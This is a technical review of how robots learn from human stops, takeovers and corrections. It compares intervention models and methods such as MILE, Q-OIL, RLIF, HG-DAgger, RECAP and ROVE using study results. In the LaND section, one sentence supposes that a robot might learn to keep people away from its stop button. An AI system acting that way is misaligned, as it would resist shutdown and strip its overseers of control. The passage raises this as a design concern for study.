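*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends stops only as a supplement to other feedback, because they are infrequent and carry little information. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain part of the reason mathematically in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. A stop amounts to a comparison between a trajectory and a shortened version of itself, so it can only provide evidence about features that occur along that trajectory. If the route never passes a laptop, stopping the robot can't show how much the person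 cares about laptops. Comparing two different routes can, if one of them passes a laptop.

When each type of response was given the same number of times, from one to twenty, demonstrations ruled out the most candidate objectives in the test grid, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. Additional stops soon became nearly useless because they kept ruling out the same objectives.

Changing the environment can help, since a new layout exposes the robot to different features. Larian and colleagues developed a method that first selects informative environments and then selects feedback within them. They tested it on plain grids and on grids with lava:

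| Feedback | Plain grids used | Lava grids used | Mean regret across the lava grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Stops | 5.8 | 12.0 | 0.188 |

On the plain grids, the robot needed fewer environments to learn from stops than from corrections or comparisons, and it had no regret on new layouts with any type of feedback. On the lava grids, it needed far more environments to learn from stops and still had some regret. But when the researchers chose feedback at random on the lava grids, stops worked better than comparisons. The simulated teacher tended to stop the robot just before it entered lava, while two randomly chosen paths often had the same amount of contact with lava.

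That teacher knew the correct objective and never made a mistake, so these results show how much a robot can learn from stops under ideal conditions. People who panic or look away would do worse. Other studies provide little comparable evidence. For example, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses Jeon and colleagues' framework to study six kinds of feedback, none of which is a stop.

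In *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), a real robot nevertheless learned to stay on the pavement from a large number of stops. A person with a remote control followed the small wheeled robot along 17.4 kilometres of pavement. The person switched off its autonomy 1,926 times, each time steering it back onto the pavement before switching autonomy on again. The robot learned to predict which steering commands would lead to a switch-off and chose commands that avoided one, without inferring an objective.

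The robot travelled an average of 87.5 metres between switch-offs on 2.3 kilometres of new pavement. A robot trained on the same data to imitate good driving averaged 13.4 metres. But the person switched off autonomy for only three reasons: hitting an obstacle, entering the street or entering a driveway. This made a stop much less ambiguous than it would be in a home. The robot also controlled only its steering, so it couldn't avoid switch-offs by standing still. A robot with more freedom might learn to keep people away from the button, so it also matters whether a robot has reason to let itself be stopped.

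## When and why do people step in?

If someone grabs a robot's arm after four seconds, the robot can learn from the grab and from the four seconds they left it alone. What it should learn depends on how people decide to intervene. If they react to mistakes at once, the mistake was the movement just before the grab. If they wait to see whether the robot recovers, the mistake happened earlier, and a robot that assumes they reacted at once will correct the wrong movement.

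Researchers call the rule for when control passes between a person and a robot a gate. When the person applies the rule, the robot can't observe it, so every learning method has to make an assumption about it.

### Four models of the decision

In the simplest model, the person compares the robot's current action with the best one available and steps in if the gap is too large. Earlier events don't affect the decision. RLIF, a paper that introduces a method for learning from takeovers, simulates people this way.

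Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, point out that people usually can't see a robot's next action in advance, so they have to act on what they expect it to do. Someone who sees a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar on the edge of a worktop will probably intervene, because they predict that the jar will break. They might not bother if the jar were plastic. For a person who would take action a themselves, the model gives

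P(step in | a) = Φ(Q(a) − Q̄ − c)

Here Q(a) is the value of the person's own action, Q̄ is the average value of the actions they expect from the robot, and c is the effort of stepping in. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, so a result of zero gives 50%. This is a probit model.

Suppose that avoiding the jar is worth 2, breaking a glass one is worth −4 and knocking over a plastic one is worth 1:

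| Situation | Collision risk the person expects | Effort c | Chance of stepping in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass jar | 50% | 1 | 98% |
| Plastic jar | 50% | 1 | 31% |
| Glass jar, robot seems careful | 10% | 1 | 34% |
| Glass jar, awkward controls | 50% | 3 | 50% |

MILE still uses the noisily rational model for the person's own action, but also accounts for what the person expects of the robot and the effort of stepping in. The robot trains two neural networks together, one to predict what the person would do and the other to predict what they expect the robot to do. Both learn from when the person stepped in and when they didn't. The first network then becomes the robot's policy.

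In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat five other methods when all learned from the same small number of interventions. This comparison favoured MILE, because the simulated people followed its model of when to intervene. On a real robot arm fitting an octagonal block through a tight hole, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the alternatives improved little.

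Korkmaz and Bıyık also tested the assumption. Ten people supervised the real arm and took over whenever they wanted, which was about 30 to 40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting that nobody would step in. But the model uses only the current state, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that people accurately predict what the robot will do, and these participants had watched the robot only three times before they started.

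*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) assumes that people consider some combinations of situation and action good enough. They leave the robot alone while it stays within this set, even if they would have acted differently, so not intervening counts as approval. As soon as the robot leaves the set, they take over and bring it back.

Their robot learns a cost for every action in every situation. The cost must be below a threshold while nobody intervenes and above it for the last few steps before a takeover. During the takeover, the person's action must have a lower cost than any alternative. *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), the group's fuller account, proves that under these assumptions the robot can learn to stay in the good-enough region about as well as its type of policy allows, using only a record of when someone pressed stop.

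They tested the method on a car one-tenth of normal size that had to learn a sharp right turn:

| What the car learned from | Steps driven by the expert before collisions stopped | Total steps | Jerkiness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Takeovers only | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Takeovers and silence | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |

The car trained only on demonstrations never learned to avoid collisions. Learning also from the times when the expert didn't intervene took longer than learning from takeovers alone, but the car drove much more smoothly. A car that copies only takeovers weaves because most of its examples are emergency steering. The expert in this test had trained to intervene consistently, which most users won't do. When a simulated expert judged similar situations inconsistently, the robot's performance stopped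 improving early. In another simulation, an expert who intervened too readily slowed learning by preventing useful mistakes, and one who hardly ever intervened taught the robot almost nothing.

Fourth, people may step in when the robot stops making progress. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) assumes a version of this, in which people take over when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck (a difficult stretch, such as lining up a peg with its hole) and hand back control once it is through.

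### Do people react to stalled progress?

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues checked these assumptions against what people did. Eight people, all familiar with teleoperation, supervised a simulated arm while it learned three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. They could take over at any time using a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 transitions (single steps from one state to the next), and people were in control for about 40,000 of them.

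The researchers trained a separate expert policy for each task and estimated how valuable every situation and action was. The value of the robot's current action, relative to the best one, was nearly the same whether or not people intervened. But people tended to take over after a period in which the value of the robot's situation had levelled off or fallen. This held for every participant and every task.

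Both results can be true. Suppose, for example, that the best route to success takes 20 more steps, and each extra step lowers the value by 1%. The situation is then worth 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. If the robot hovers for one step, that action is worth 0.99²¹, or 0.81, so it looks almost as good as the best action. But after hovering for ten steps, the robot is still at 0.82 when it could have reached 0.90. Each step was only a small mistake, but the person has watched the robot make no progress for ten steps.

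The researchers turned this into a model of when people intervene. If V is the value of a situation when everything goes as well as possible from then on, the model compares the present with k steps earlier:

P(step in) = p₁ if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and p₀ otherwise

The threshold δ decides what counts as a stall, and p₁ is higher than p₀. With k = 10 and δ = 0.05, the hovering robot gained nothing and counts as stalled, while a robot that made full progress gained 0.09 and doesn't. The researchers chose one k and one δ for all participants and tasks, then tested the model on interventions they had held back:

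| Model | Predicted interventions that happened | Actual interventions that it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at people's average rate | 8% | 8% |
| Reaction to a single bad action | 11% | 45% |
| Stalled progress | 18% | 61% |

The progress model is clearly the best of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions were wrong. People often watched a stalled robot without stepping in, so a stall only partly explains why people step in.

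Teegavarapu and colleagues wanted the progress model mainly to test learning algorithms without recruiting people each time. Four people trained robots with six algorithms on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success. Simulated people who followed the progress model produced the same ranking, but those who followed the other two models of intervention didn't. Six algorithms can be ordered in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. Still, this was one ranking from four users, and two of the six algorithms were versions of the researchers' own method. A different set of algorithms could easily produce a worse match.

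The study's appendix also weakens the main finding, because it describes participants as intervening when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If those were their instructions, the result partly shows that people did as they were told. The tasks also rewarded only success, whereas someone who doesn't want a robot to carry coffee over their laptop may intervene while the arm is moving steadily towards its goal.

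### How good are the corrections?

In the same recordings, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. The researchers estimate that the average action during a takeover left the robot with about three times as many steps to go as the best action would have, compared with about twice as many for full demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took control.

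Some of this may be due to the controls, since a 3D mouse is an awkward way to move a gripper. A person might also back the gripper away from an object to try a better grasp. The expert policy would count that as lost progress because it could have succeeded from the original position. There is also often more than one good solution, so the robot might learn to grasp an object from the left while its supervisor keeps steering it to the right. By the end of training, the robots often chose actions that scored higher than those of the people who had corrected them.

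A takeover is better evidence that something was wrong than that every movement the person made was right. Q-OIL's learning algorithm therefore treats corrections as suggestions to explore.

### How long people wait

People also differ in how long they tolerate a stalled robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. Everyone saw the same recorded movements and could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to drive to. In each tunnel, the robot eventually got stuck at a place the researchers had chosen.

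The eleven novices stepped in significantly earlier than the eleven intermediate and five experienced operators. The novices mentioned obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot being stuck near a wall. Operators who knew more about robots gave it longer to recover. This fits the idea that people respond to stalls, but it also suggests that a single waiting time won't suit everyone. The result is tentative because the experienced group was so small and the statistical test seems to treat each person's four decisions as independent. Participants could also intervene only once, which may have made some of them hold back.

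A robot that learns from a novice should look for the problem in the last moment or two before the person steps in, but it may have to look further back with an experienced supervisor. It would first need a way to tell novices from experienced supervisors.

### What the timing of a push reveals

The supervisors in the studies above worked through a screen, but participants in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) stood next to a real robot arm and pushed it. Each of the 120 participants watched the robot place 64 shapes into holes of matching colours, and together they made 3,585 corrections. The robot sometimes headed for the wrong hole or missed the holes altogether. Participants believed that it was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but it was following routes planned in advance.

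The researchers trained a neural network to predict when people would first correct each movement. They gave it seven measurements of the robot's motion, including whether the arm was heading straight for the goal, how smoothly it moved, how easy its goal was to guess and how efficient its route was. A second network received only the efficiency measure, which stood in for the noisily rational model. The network with all seven measurements predicted corrections better, especially when the data included late ones.

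Removing the efficiency measure made the predictions worse for most groups of corrections, which suggests that people care about efficiency. Removing the distance to the goal improved the predictions, except when the data included the latest corrections. The researchers used distance as their measure of progress, but this result doesn't clearly count against the progress model. Distance at one moment isn't the same as progress over several seconds, and whether the arm is heading for the goal already gives some indication of how fast it is getting there. The robots also failed in different ways. An arm can move steadily towards the wrong hole without stalling, whereas a robot still learning to grasp an object often stalls.

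Wang and colleagues then used the timing to work out which hole the person wanted. Their formula combines two sources of evidence:

P(goal | correction) ∝ P(time | goal)^0.8 · P(first push | goal)^0.2

Suppose the robot is heading for the blue hole when someone pushes it. The direction of the push slightly favours blue, with probabilities of 0.6 for blue and 0.4 for red. But people who want blue rarely interrupt a robot that is already going there. If the probability of a push at that moment is 0.05 for someone who wants blue and 0.30 for someone who wants red, the formula gives red a 79% chance.

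For corrections that began in the first 90% of the movement, using both the timing and the push gave a more accurate estimate than using either alone. When the researchers also included later corrections, adding timing made the estimate less accurate than using the push alone. By that point the person is usually holding the arm close to the right hole, so the arm's position already shows which hole it is.

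Timing also added nothing once the robot knew where the person had let go, because most people released the arm very close to the hole they wanted. Timing would mainly be useful for letting a robot start helping before the person finishes pushing. The researchers tested this only on recorded data, so they don't know how people would react to a robot that anticipated them.

### Do people correct competent robots sooner?

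A supervisor also knows how well the robot has done so far. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, an earlier study with the same kind of task, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assigned 60 people to robots programmed to succeed in either 25% or 75% of attempts. They also varied how the arm moved. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path, legible motion exaggerated its direction early on so that people could guess the goal sooner, and illegible motion started towards the wrong goals.

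The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later. They reported the opposite. With legible motion, people stepped in after 13.6 seconds on average for the competent robot and 14.8 seconds for the incompetent one, and the difference was similar with predictable motion. Legibility had no significant effect on how well people judged whether a correction was necessary, but competence did:

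| Reported result | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Uncorrected attempts that were failures | 4.1% | 7.1% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot of a competent robot and quickly correct small deviations, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. That is plausible, but the reported numbers are inconsistent. The incompetent robot planned to fail in 48 of its 64 attempts. If people missed 11.3% of those failures, about five went uncorrected, along with nearly all of the 16 successes. Failures would then make up about 26% of the uncorrected attempts, far more than the reported 4.1%. For the competent robot, the same calculation gives about 1% instead of the reported 7.1%.

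Swapping the labels of the two groups gives roughly 4% and 9%, which is much closer to the reported figures. If the labels were switched by mistake, the correct findings would be the reverse of those reported and would match what the researchers had expected. Their 2026 paper repeats the original conclusion, but the direction of the effect is uncertain until someone rechecks the data.

The answer matters for methods that treat silence as approval. The researchers recommend trusting silence less when the robot is competent. But with either set of labels, the first two rows of the table imply that silence is less reliable for the robot that fails more often, because people have more failures to miss.

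The study also tested the common assumption that people trade effort against precision. Corrections that took more force tended to be more precise, but the link was weak. When the robot was incompetent, the link was weaker for legible motion than for predictable motion.

### When people step in too late

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, assume that people become slower to intervene as a robot improves, because they trust it to recover. Wang and colleagues reported the opposite. People may also be slow because they are distracted or don't notice a small error until it has grown. Zhu and colleagues saw such delays without trying to produce them while collecting data for simulated driving tasks. Sometimes the expert saw the car drifting and waited to see if it would correct itself, and sometimes they took over too late to prevent a crash.

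In their model, a person steps in when the errors within a recent window add up to more than a threshold. If a car drifts off course with an error of 0.25 per step, an attentive person with a threshold of 1 takes over at the fifth step, and a distracted person with a threshold of 3 at the thirteenth. A single error larger than 3 would make both react immediately. This model is similar to the progress model, since each wasted step adds to the total.

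When people take over late, a robot learns how to recover from mistakes but not how to avoid them. If someone grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree, for example, the car learns how to swerve around trees but not how to stay on the road. In tests with a simulated humanoid and equal amounts of takeover data, a robot that imitated the takeovers earned an average reward of 4,165 when a simulated expert took over after short delays, 3,714 after moderate delays and 3,343 after long ones.

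Delays are even worse for a robot that treats silence as approval, because it learns that the drifting was fine. Zhu and colleagues' own method asks the expert to label each delay on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that was already unavoidable. The robot then learns costs by comparing stretches of driving. A stretch that made even a tolerant supervisor step in must have been worse than one that an equally or more attentive supervisor let pass. On a simulated motorway with human experts, the methods ended up with very different results:

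| Method | Runs that ended in a crash or off the road | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Silence as approval (Spencer and colleagues) | 100% | 130 |
| Imitating takeovers only | 85% | 510 |
| Delay labels | 34% | 928 |

The new method also learned from unsupervised runs that had ended badly. Without them, its failure rate rose to 50%, still far lower than the alternatives' rates. With much cruder delay labels, it was 58%. Its advantage over the alternatives was smaller at a roundabout and a junction. The researchers tried different settings for the silence method. However, Spencer and colleagues had designed it for an expert who intervened promptly, so these conditions were about as unfavourable to it as possible.

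### What is left of the noisily rational model?

These results conflict most directly with one use of the noisily rational model, in which the person decides afresh at every step whether to step in, based on the robot's current action. The model itself assumes only that people tend to choose better options, and waiting can be one of those options.

Suppose that taking over requires 1 unit of effort from a person, and that watching a struggling robot for two more seconds requires 0.2. If they think there is a 60% chance that it will recover by itself, the expected effort of waiting is 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6, so it is better to wait. If they put the chance at 10%, the expected effort rises to 1.1, so it is better to step in now. It can therefore be rational not to step in while the robot does badly. This would also explain why experienced operators wait longer, if they know which problems the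 robot can recover from. A robot designed to expect immediate reactions would wrongly interpret this waiting as approval.

The quality of the corrections is harder to reconcile with a high β. If a supervisor's action beats the robot's only 52% of the time, copying it is barely better than choosing between the two at random. Yet when people pushed a real robot arm towards a hole, the place where they let go was an excellent guide to what they wanted. A robot might do better with a separate β for each part of a correction, giving more weight to the final position than to the movements that led to it. The two studies used different tasks and controls, so this still needs a direct test.

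These errors are systematic, so lowering β for everyone isn't enough either. A distracted person is consistently late, and a novice tends to be early. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models such limits separately. Its simulated driver misjudges distances, overreacts to objects that approach quickly and responds after a delay, and the model adjusts these traits to the real driver during the takeover. In a study with 41 drivers, it predicted more of the dangerous takeovers than versions that didn't adapt, and predicted them earlier. The model covers the first seconds after a driver takes control, but a model of the decision to step in could include the same kinds of limits.

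The noisily rational model was also of some use in these studies. Efficiency helped to predict when people would push the arm, and MILE, which builds on the model, predicted the interventions of ten real people better than a neural network that didn't assume noisy rationality. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared their progress model only with random interventions and reactions to single bad actions, so they haven't shown that it predicts people better than MILE does.

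## How do robots learn from teleoperated takeovers?

Someone who takes over a robot by remote control gives it far more data than someone who pushes its arm. If the robot acts 50 times a second, a four-second takeover provides 200 actions, along with a record of what the robot was doing just before. Researchers disagree about what the robot should learn from this data. Some methods train the robot to copy the person's actions, while others rely more on the mistake that came before them.

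### Inferring a goal from a joystick

In shared autonomy, a person and a robot control the same movement together. The person might use a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of several cups while the robot adds its own motion. To help, the robot has to work out which cup the person wants.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, have the robot keep a probability for every possible goal g and update it after each joystick input, assuming that people's inputs tend to serve their goals. The robot then chooses the action a with the lowest expected cost:

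Σ P(g | inputs)·C(s, a; g)

Here C is the remaining cost of reaching goal g after taking action a in state s. Suppose one cup is on the left and another is on the right. Moving straight ahead leaves a cost of 8 for either cup, while moving left leaves 7 for the left cup and 12 for the right one. If the robot is 60% sure the person wants the left cup, moving left has an expected cost of 9, so it moves straight ahead. At 90%, the expected cost of moving left falls to 7.5, so it moves left.

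The robot can therefore help before it knows the goal. Many earlier systems waited until they were confident, but *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) points out that this may not happen until the person has almost reached the cup. In the 2015 user study, people finished tasks faster and with less input than with a system that predicted the goal first. Their ratings were mixed, though, because they gained speed but lost some control.

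In shared autonomy, the robot can reach every goal but has to infer which one the person has in mind. Takeovers are usually for tasks with a known goal, such as folding a shirt, that the robot can't do reliably.

### Why copying demonstrations isn't enough

The simplest way to teach a skill is behavioural cloning, in which the robot learns to predict what a person did in each recorded situation. But a small mistake can take the robot into a situation that isn't in the recordings. With no examples to copy, it makes more mistakes and drifts further from the recorded situations.

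Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and once it makes one, every later step is also wrong. It takes an average of 4.9 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, almost four times as many. A robot that recovered immediately would average only 0.1 and 0.2 wrong steps.

DAgger, a method from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), collects examples in the situations where the robot ends up. The robot acts, an expert labels each situation it visited with the correct action, and the robot trains on the enlarged dataset. In theory, total error then grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. The method outperformed earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game and playing *Super Mario Bros.*

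People find it awkward to label actions without controlling the robot. A driver who turns a wheel and sees no response may feel that the controls are lagging, and steer badly as a result. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the person decide when to take over and gives them full control until they hand it back. HG stands for "human-gated". In simulated and real driving tests, this worked better than both DAgger and behavioural cloning.

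### What can a robot learn from one takeover?

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup to a coaster. It acts by itself in steps 1 to 5 and starts to move over a laptop. A person takes over in steps 6 to 9 and steers the cup around the laptop. The robot resumes at step 10 and puts the cup on the coaster at step 12.

HG-DAgger treats the person's actions as expert labels. For this episode, the robot minimises

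−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ), for t = 6 to 9

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that its policy gives to the person's action. The robot learns how to get around the laptop, but the episode doesn't teach it that step 5 was a mistake or that steps 10 to 12 went well.

*Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) introduced Sirius, which also copies actions but gives each one a weight:

−Σ wₜ·log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Sirius gives a high weight to the person's actions and a low weight to the steps just before the takeover, since stepping in suggests that the person had stopped trusting the robot. It can also learn from the robot's successful steps, which HG-DAgger ignores.

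Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLIF* that people can often recognise a mistake without knowing the best way to correct it. Their method therefore ignores how well the person steered. It gives step 5 a reward of −1 and every other step 0, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy with the highest total reward. Earlier steps share some of the penalty because they led to step 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, which makes later rewards count for less, the penalty is worth −0.9 at step 4 and −0.66 at step 1.

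HIL-SERL, from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses a separate reward for completing the task. The robot stores its own actions and the person's together and learns a critic, Q, that estimates how much reward will follow each action. The critic's target is

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and a′ is the action the robot itself would take in the next situation, s′. Suppose the reward is 1 for putting the cup on the coaster and 0 otherwise. If the robot has learned to finish the task from where the person took over, as they did, step 5 is worth 0.9⁷, or 0.48. If it would fail from there, step 5 is worth close to 0.

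RECAP marks each action as good or bad by how much progress it makes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, first train a value function, V, to predict the negative of the number of steps left before the robot succeeds. Failed attempts get a large negative value. The advantage of an action is the reward over the next N steps plus the change in value:

A = rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

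Here n stands for N, o is what the robot observes, and each step has a reward of −1 until the task ends. With N = 1, an action that takes the robot from six steps from finishing the task to five has an advantage of −1 − 5 + 6 = 0. If the robot is still six steps from finishing after the action, the advantage is −1. An action counts as good if its advantage is above a threshold, which the researchers usually set so that about 40% of the robot's own data qualified.

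The policy then learns from every action, with and without the label I:

−log π(a | o) − α·log π(a | I, o)

The number α sets the weight of the labelled version. When the robot works by itself, it runs the policy with the label set to "good". RECAP always labels the person's own actions as good, even if they made no progress.

*Q-OIL* starts from the same kind of task reward as HIL-SERL and adds a small bonus, b, to each step under human control. A single critic would pass this bonus back to step 5. With b = 0.025 and a discount factor of 0.99, it would make step 5 look about 0.10 better, which would reward the robot for making a mistake that led to a takeover. The method therefore uses two critics with these targets:

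Task critic: r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Optimistic critic: r + b·(1 during a takeover) + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The second critic guides the policy, but its estimate of the future comes from the first critic, so the bonus stays on steps 6 to 9. The robot also copies the person's actions a little. As takeovers become a smaller share of the data, the bonus matters less.

The table shows what the methods do with the same 12 steps:

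| Method | Steps 1–4 | Step 5 | Steps 6–9 (person) | Steps 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Ignores | Ignores | Copies | Ignores |
| Sirius | Copies | Gives a low weight | Copies with a high weight | Copies |
| RLIF | Reward 0 | Reward −1 | Reward 0 | Reward 0 |
| HIL-SERL | Reward 0 | Reward 0 | Reward 0 | Reward 1 at the end |
| RECAP | Labels by progress | Labels by progress | Always labels as good | Labels by progress |
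| Q-OIL | Reward 0 | Reward 0 | Bonus and some copying | Reward 1 at the end |

### Is the timing of a takeover enough?

RLIF has the least to learn from, since it uses neither a task reward nor the assumption that the person steers well. Luo and colleagues tested it with simulated experts who controlled the robot with varying skill. The experts usually stepped in when a separate value function judged their own action to be clearly better than the robot's. A score of 100 matches a good reference policy:

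| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen in a robot hand | About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Rotating a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Hopping on one leg | About 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping on one leg | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF did far better than its worst experts, while HG-DAgger's scores fell as the experts got worse. RLIF did worse when takeovers were random, so their timing was informative. But timing can't explain all of RLIF's success, because the hopping robot still scored 75 with random takeovers and a poor expert, although its score varied a lot between runs.

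The researchers also derived limits on how far each method can fall short of the best possible policy:

RLIF: min(V\* − V_judge, V\* − V_control) + δε/(1 − γ)

DAgger: V\* − V_control + δε/(1 − γ)

V\* is the value of the best policy, V_control is the value of the person's own steering, and V_judge is the value of the policy the person compares the robot with. The last term of the limit depends on how bad an action has to be before the person steps in (δ) and how often the learned policy differs from theirs (ε). If V\* is 100, V_judge is 95 and V_control is 60, the first part of the limit is 5 for RLIF and 40 for DAgger. These are worst-case limits, so RLIF may not do better on a particular task.

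RLIF depends on good judgement about when to take over. In the simulations, a value function made that judgement, and RLIF did worse when the function was less accurate. Real people often wait until a robot has stalled, so the step just before a takeover may not be the one that caused the problem.

Luo and colleagues also used RLIF to train a real arm under a person's supervision. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance in six rounds, which took 20 minutes, and succeeded in every test. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success in seven rounds. But when four people supervised simulated robots for *Q-OIL*, RLIF failed to learn within the training budget of 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other. It might have learned with more practice.

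### Takeovers in a large robot model

π\*0.6 is a vision-language-action model, which means that it takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. The company Physical Intelligence first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. It then used RECAP to improve the model on particular tasks, with people judging whether each attempt had succeeded.

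Amin and colleagues compared the final models with versions that had learned from demonstrations of the same task but hadn't yet practised it. Throughput is the number of successful attempts per hour, so it measures both speed and reliability.

| Task | Attempts without takeovers | Attempts with takeovers | Result of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round | None | Throughput up by about 50% after two rounds |
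| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled |
| Assembling boxes | 600 per round | 360 per round | Throughput doubled after two rounds |

Failure rates on the varied laundry and espresso tasks fell by about half. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers tested with button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. They also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight.

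These results show that a robot can become faster and more reliable by practising with occasional takeovers, but not how much the takeovers helped, because the researchers didn't repeat the training without them. The T-shirt robot improved with no takeovers, so practice with a success label accounts for some of the gain. The researchers expect takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. They rely on the robot's own attempts for finer improvements such as speed, and found it hard to correct the T-shirt robot once it was nearly as fast as a person.

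In another test, the robot had to stop folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text describes this as learning without takeovers, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment, so we can't tell from this result whether takeovers were necessary.

RECAP seems to make good use of the data. On the T-shirt task, the researchers trained two other reinforcement learning methods on the same attempts, and both had much lower throughput. One of them gives little weight to poor actions, whereas RECAP keeps those actions and labels them as bad.

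### When the person controls the robot badly

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that labelling every human action as good makes sense only if people always give good corrections, and that even experts can't guarantee this. Their robot had two arms with simple grippers, which are fairly easy to operate, but a humanoid with dexterous hands is much harder to operate.

In *ROVE* (2026), from the company XPENG, an operator takes over such a robot using a virtual-reality headset and a motion-capture system that maps their body and hands onto the robot. The operator tries to match the robot's pose before taking over, but the match is never perfect, and they can't feel what the robot is touching. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hand back or spend time adjusting before they make any progress.

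If this happened in steps 6 and 7 of the cup example, HG-DAgger would teach the robot to hesitate. Copying also goes wrong when two good solutions conflict. If one person steers ten centimetres to the left of an obstacle and another ten centimetres to the right, a policy that can only represent a single average movement would go straight into it.

ROVE separates this adjustment period from the recovery that follows. Its reward is 0 for success and −1 for ordinary steps, with a penalty of −500 for a failed attempt and at the end of the adjustment period. In the cup example, everything up to step 7 would look like part of a failure, and steps 8 and 9 would count as the start of a recovery.

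The robot then estimates the value of each situation using a loss that gives more weight to the better outcomes in the data. If one recovery from a situation had a value of −10 and another had −50, an ordinary average would be −30, but ROVE's setting of 0.7 gives −22. The robot labels actions as good or bad in much the same way as RECAP, but it doesn't automatically label people's actions as good. The value function also learns from 180 videos per task of people doing the task with their own hands, half of which show failures.

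Over three rounds of practice, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing marks from a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. It had the best average success rate among the methods that learned from practice. HG-DAgger did worse on both tasks than a robot trained only on the original demonstrations, and it often moved hesitantly. This is the clearest evidence that copying takeovers can do harm. ROVE also beat a version of RECAP, even though that version automatically labelled people's actions as good only after the adjustment period.

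The researchers also moved the penalty to the start of the takeover, so that the person's hesitation counted as part of the recovery. With other settings equal, whiteboard success fell from 65% to 50%. A difference of three attempts out of 20 is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with HG-DAgger's failure.

*Q-OIL* reached a similar conclusion with robot arms. Its researchers had already found that people's corrections were often worse than the robot's own actions. Most methods, including HG-DAgger, learned well from perfect simulated supervisors, but Q-OIL's lead grew as the supervisors got worse. It also did best when four real people supervised simulated robots.

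On a real arm, one person supervised training on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. *Q-OIL* reports success rates 10 to 50% higher than the alternatives, with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers then used the method to improve a large pretrained model on two-armed tasks. They compared it with the same kind of reinforcement learning and copying, but without the bonus:

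| Measure | Without the bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% |
| Poured coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% |
| Training under human control, bottle task | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Training under human control, coffee task | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The bottle result comes from 30 attempts per method and is hard to explain by luck in testing. The coffee result is much less certain because it comes from only ten.

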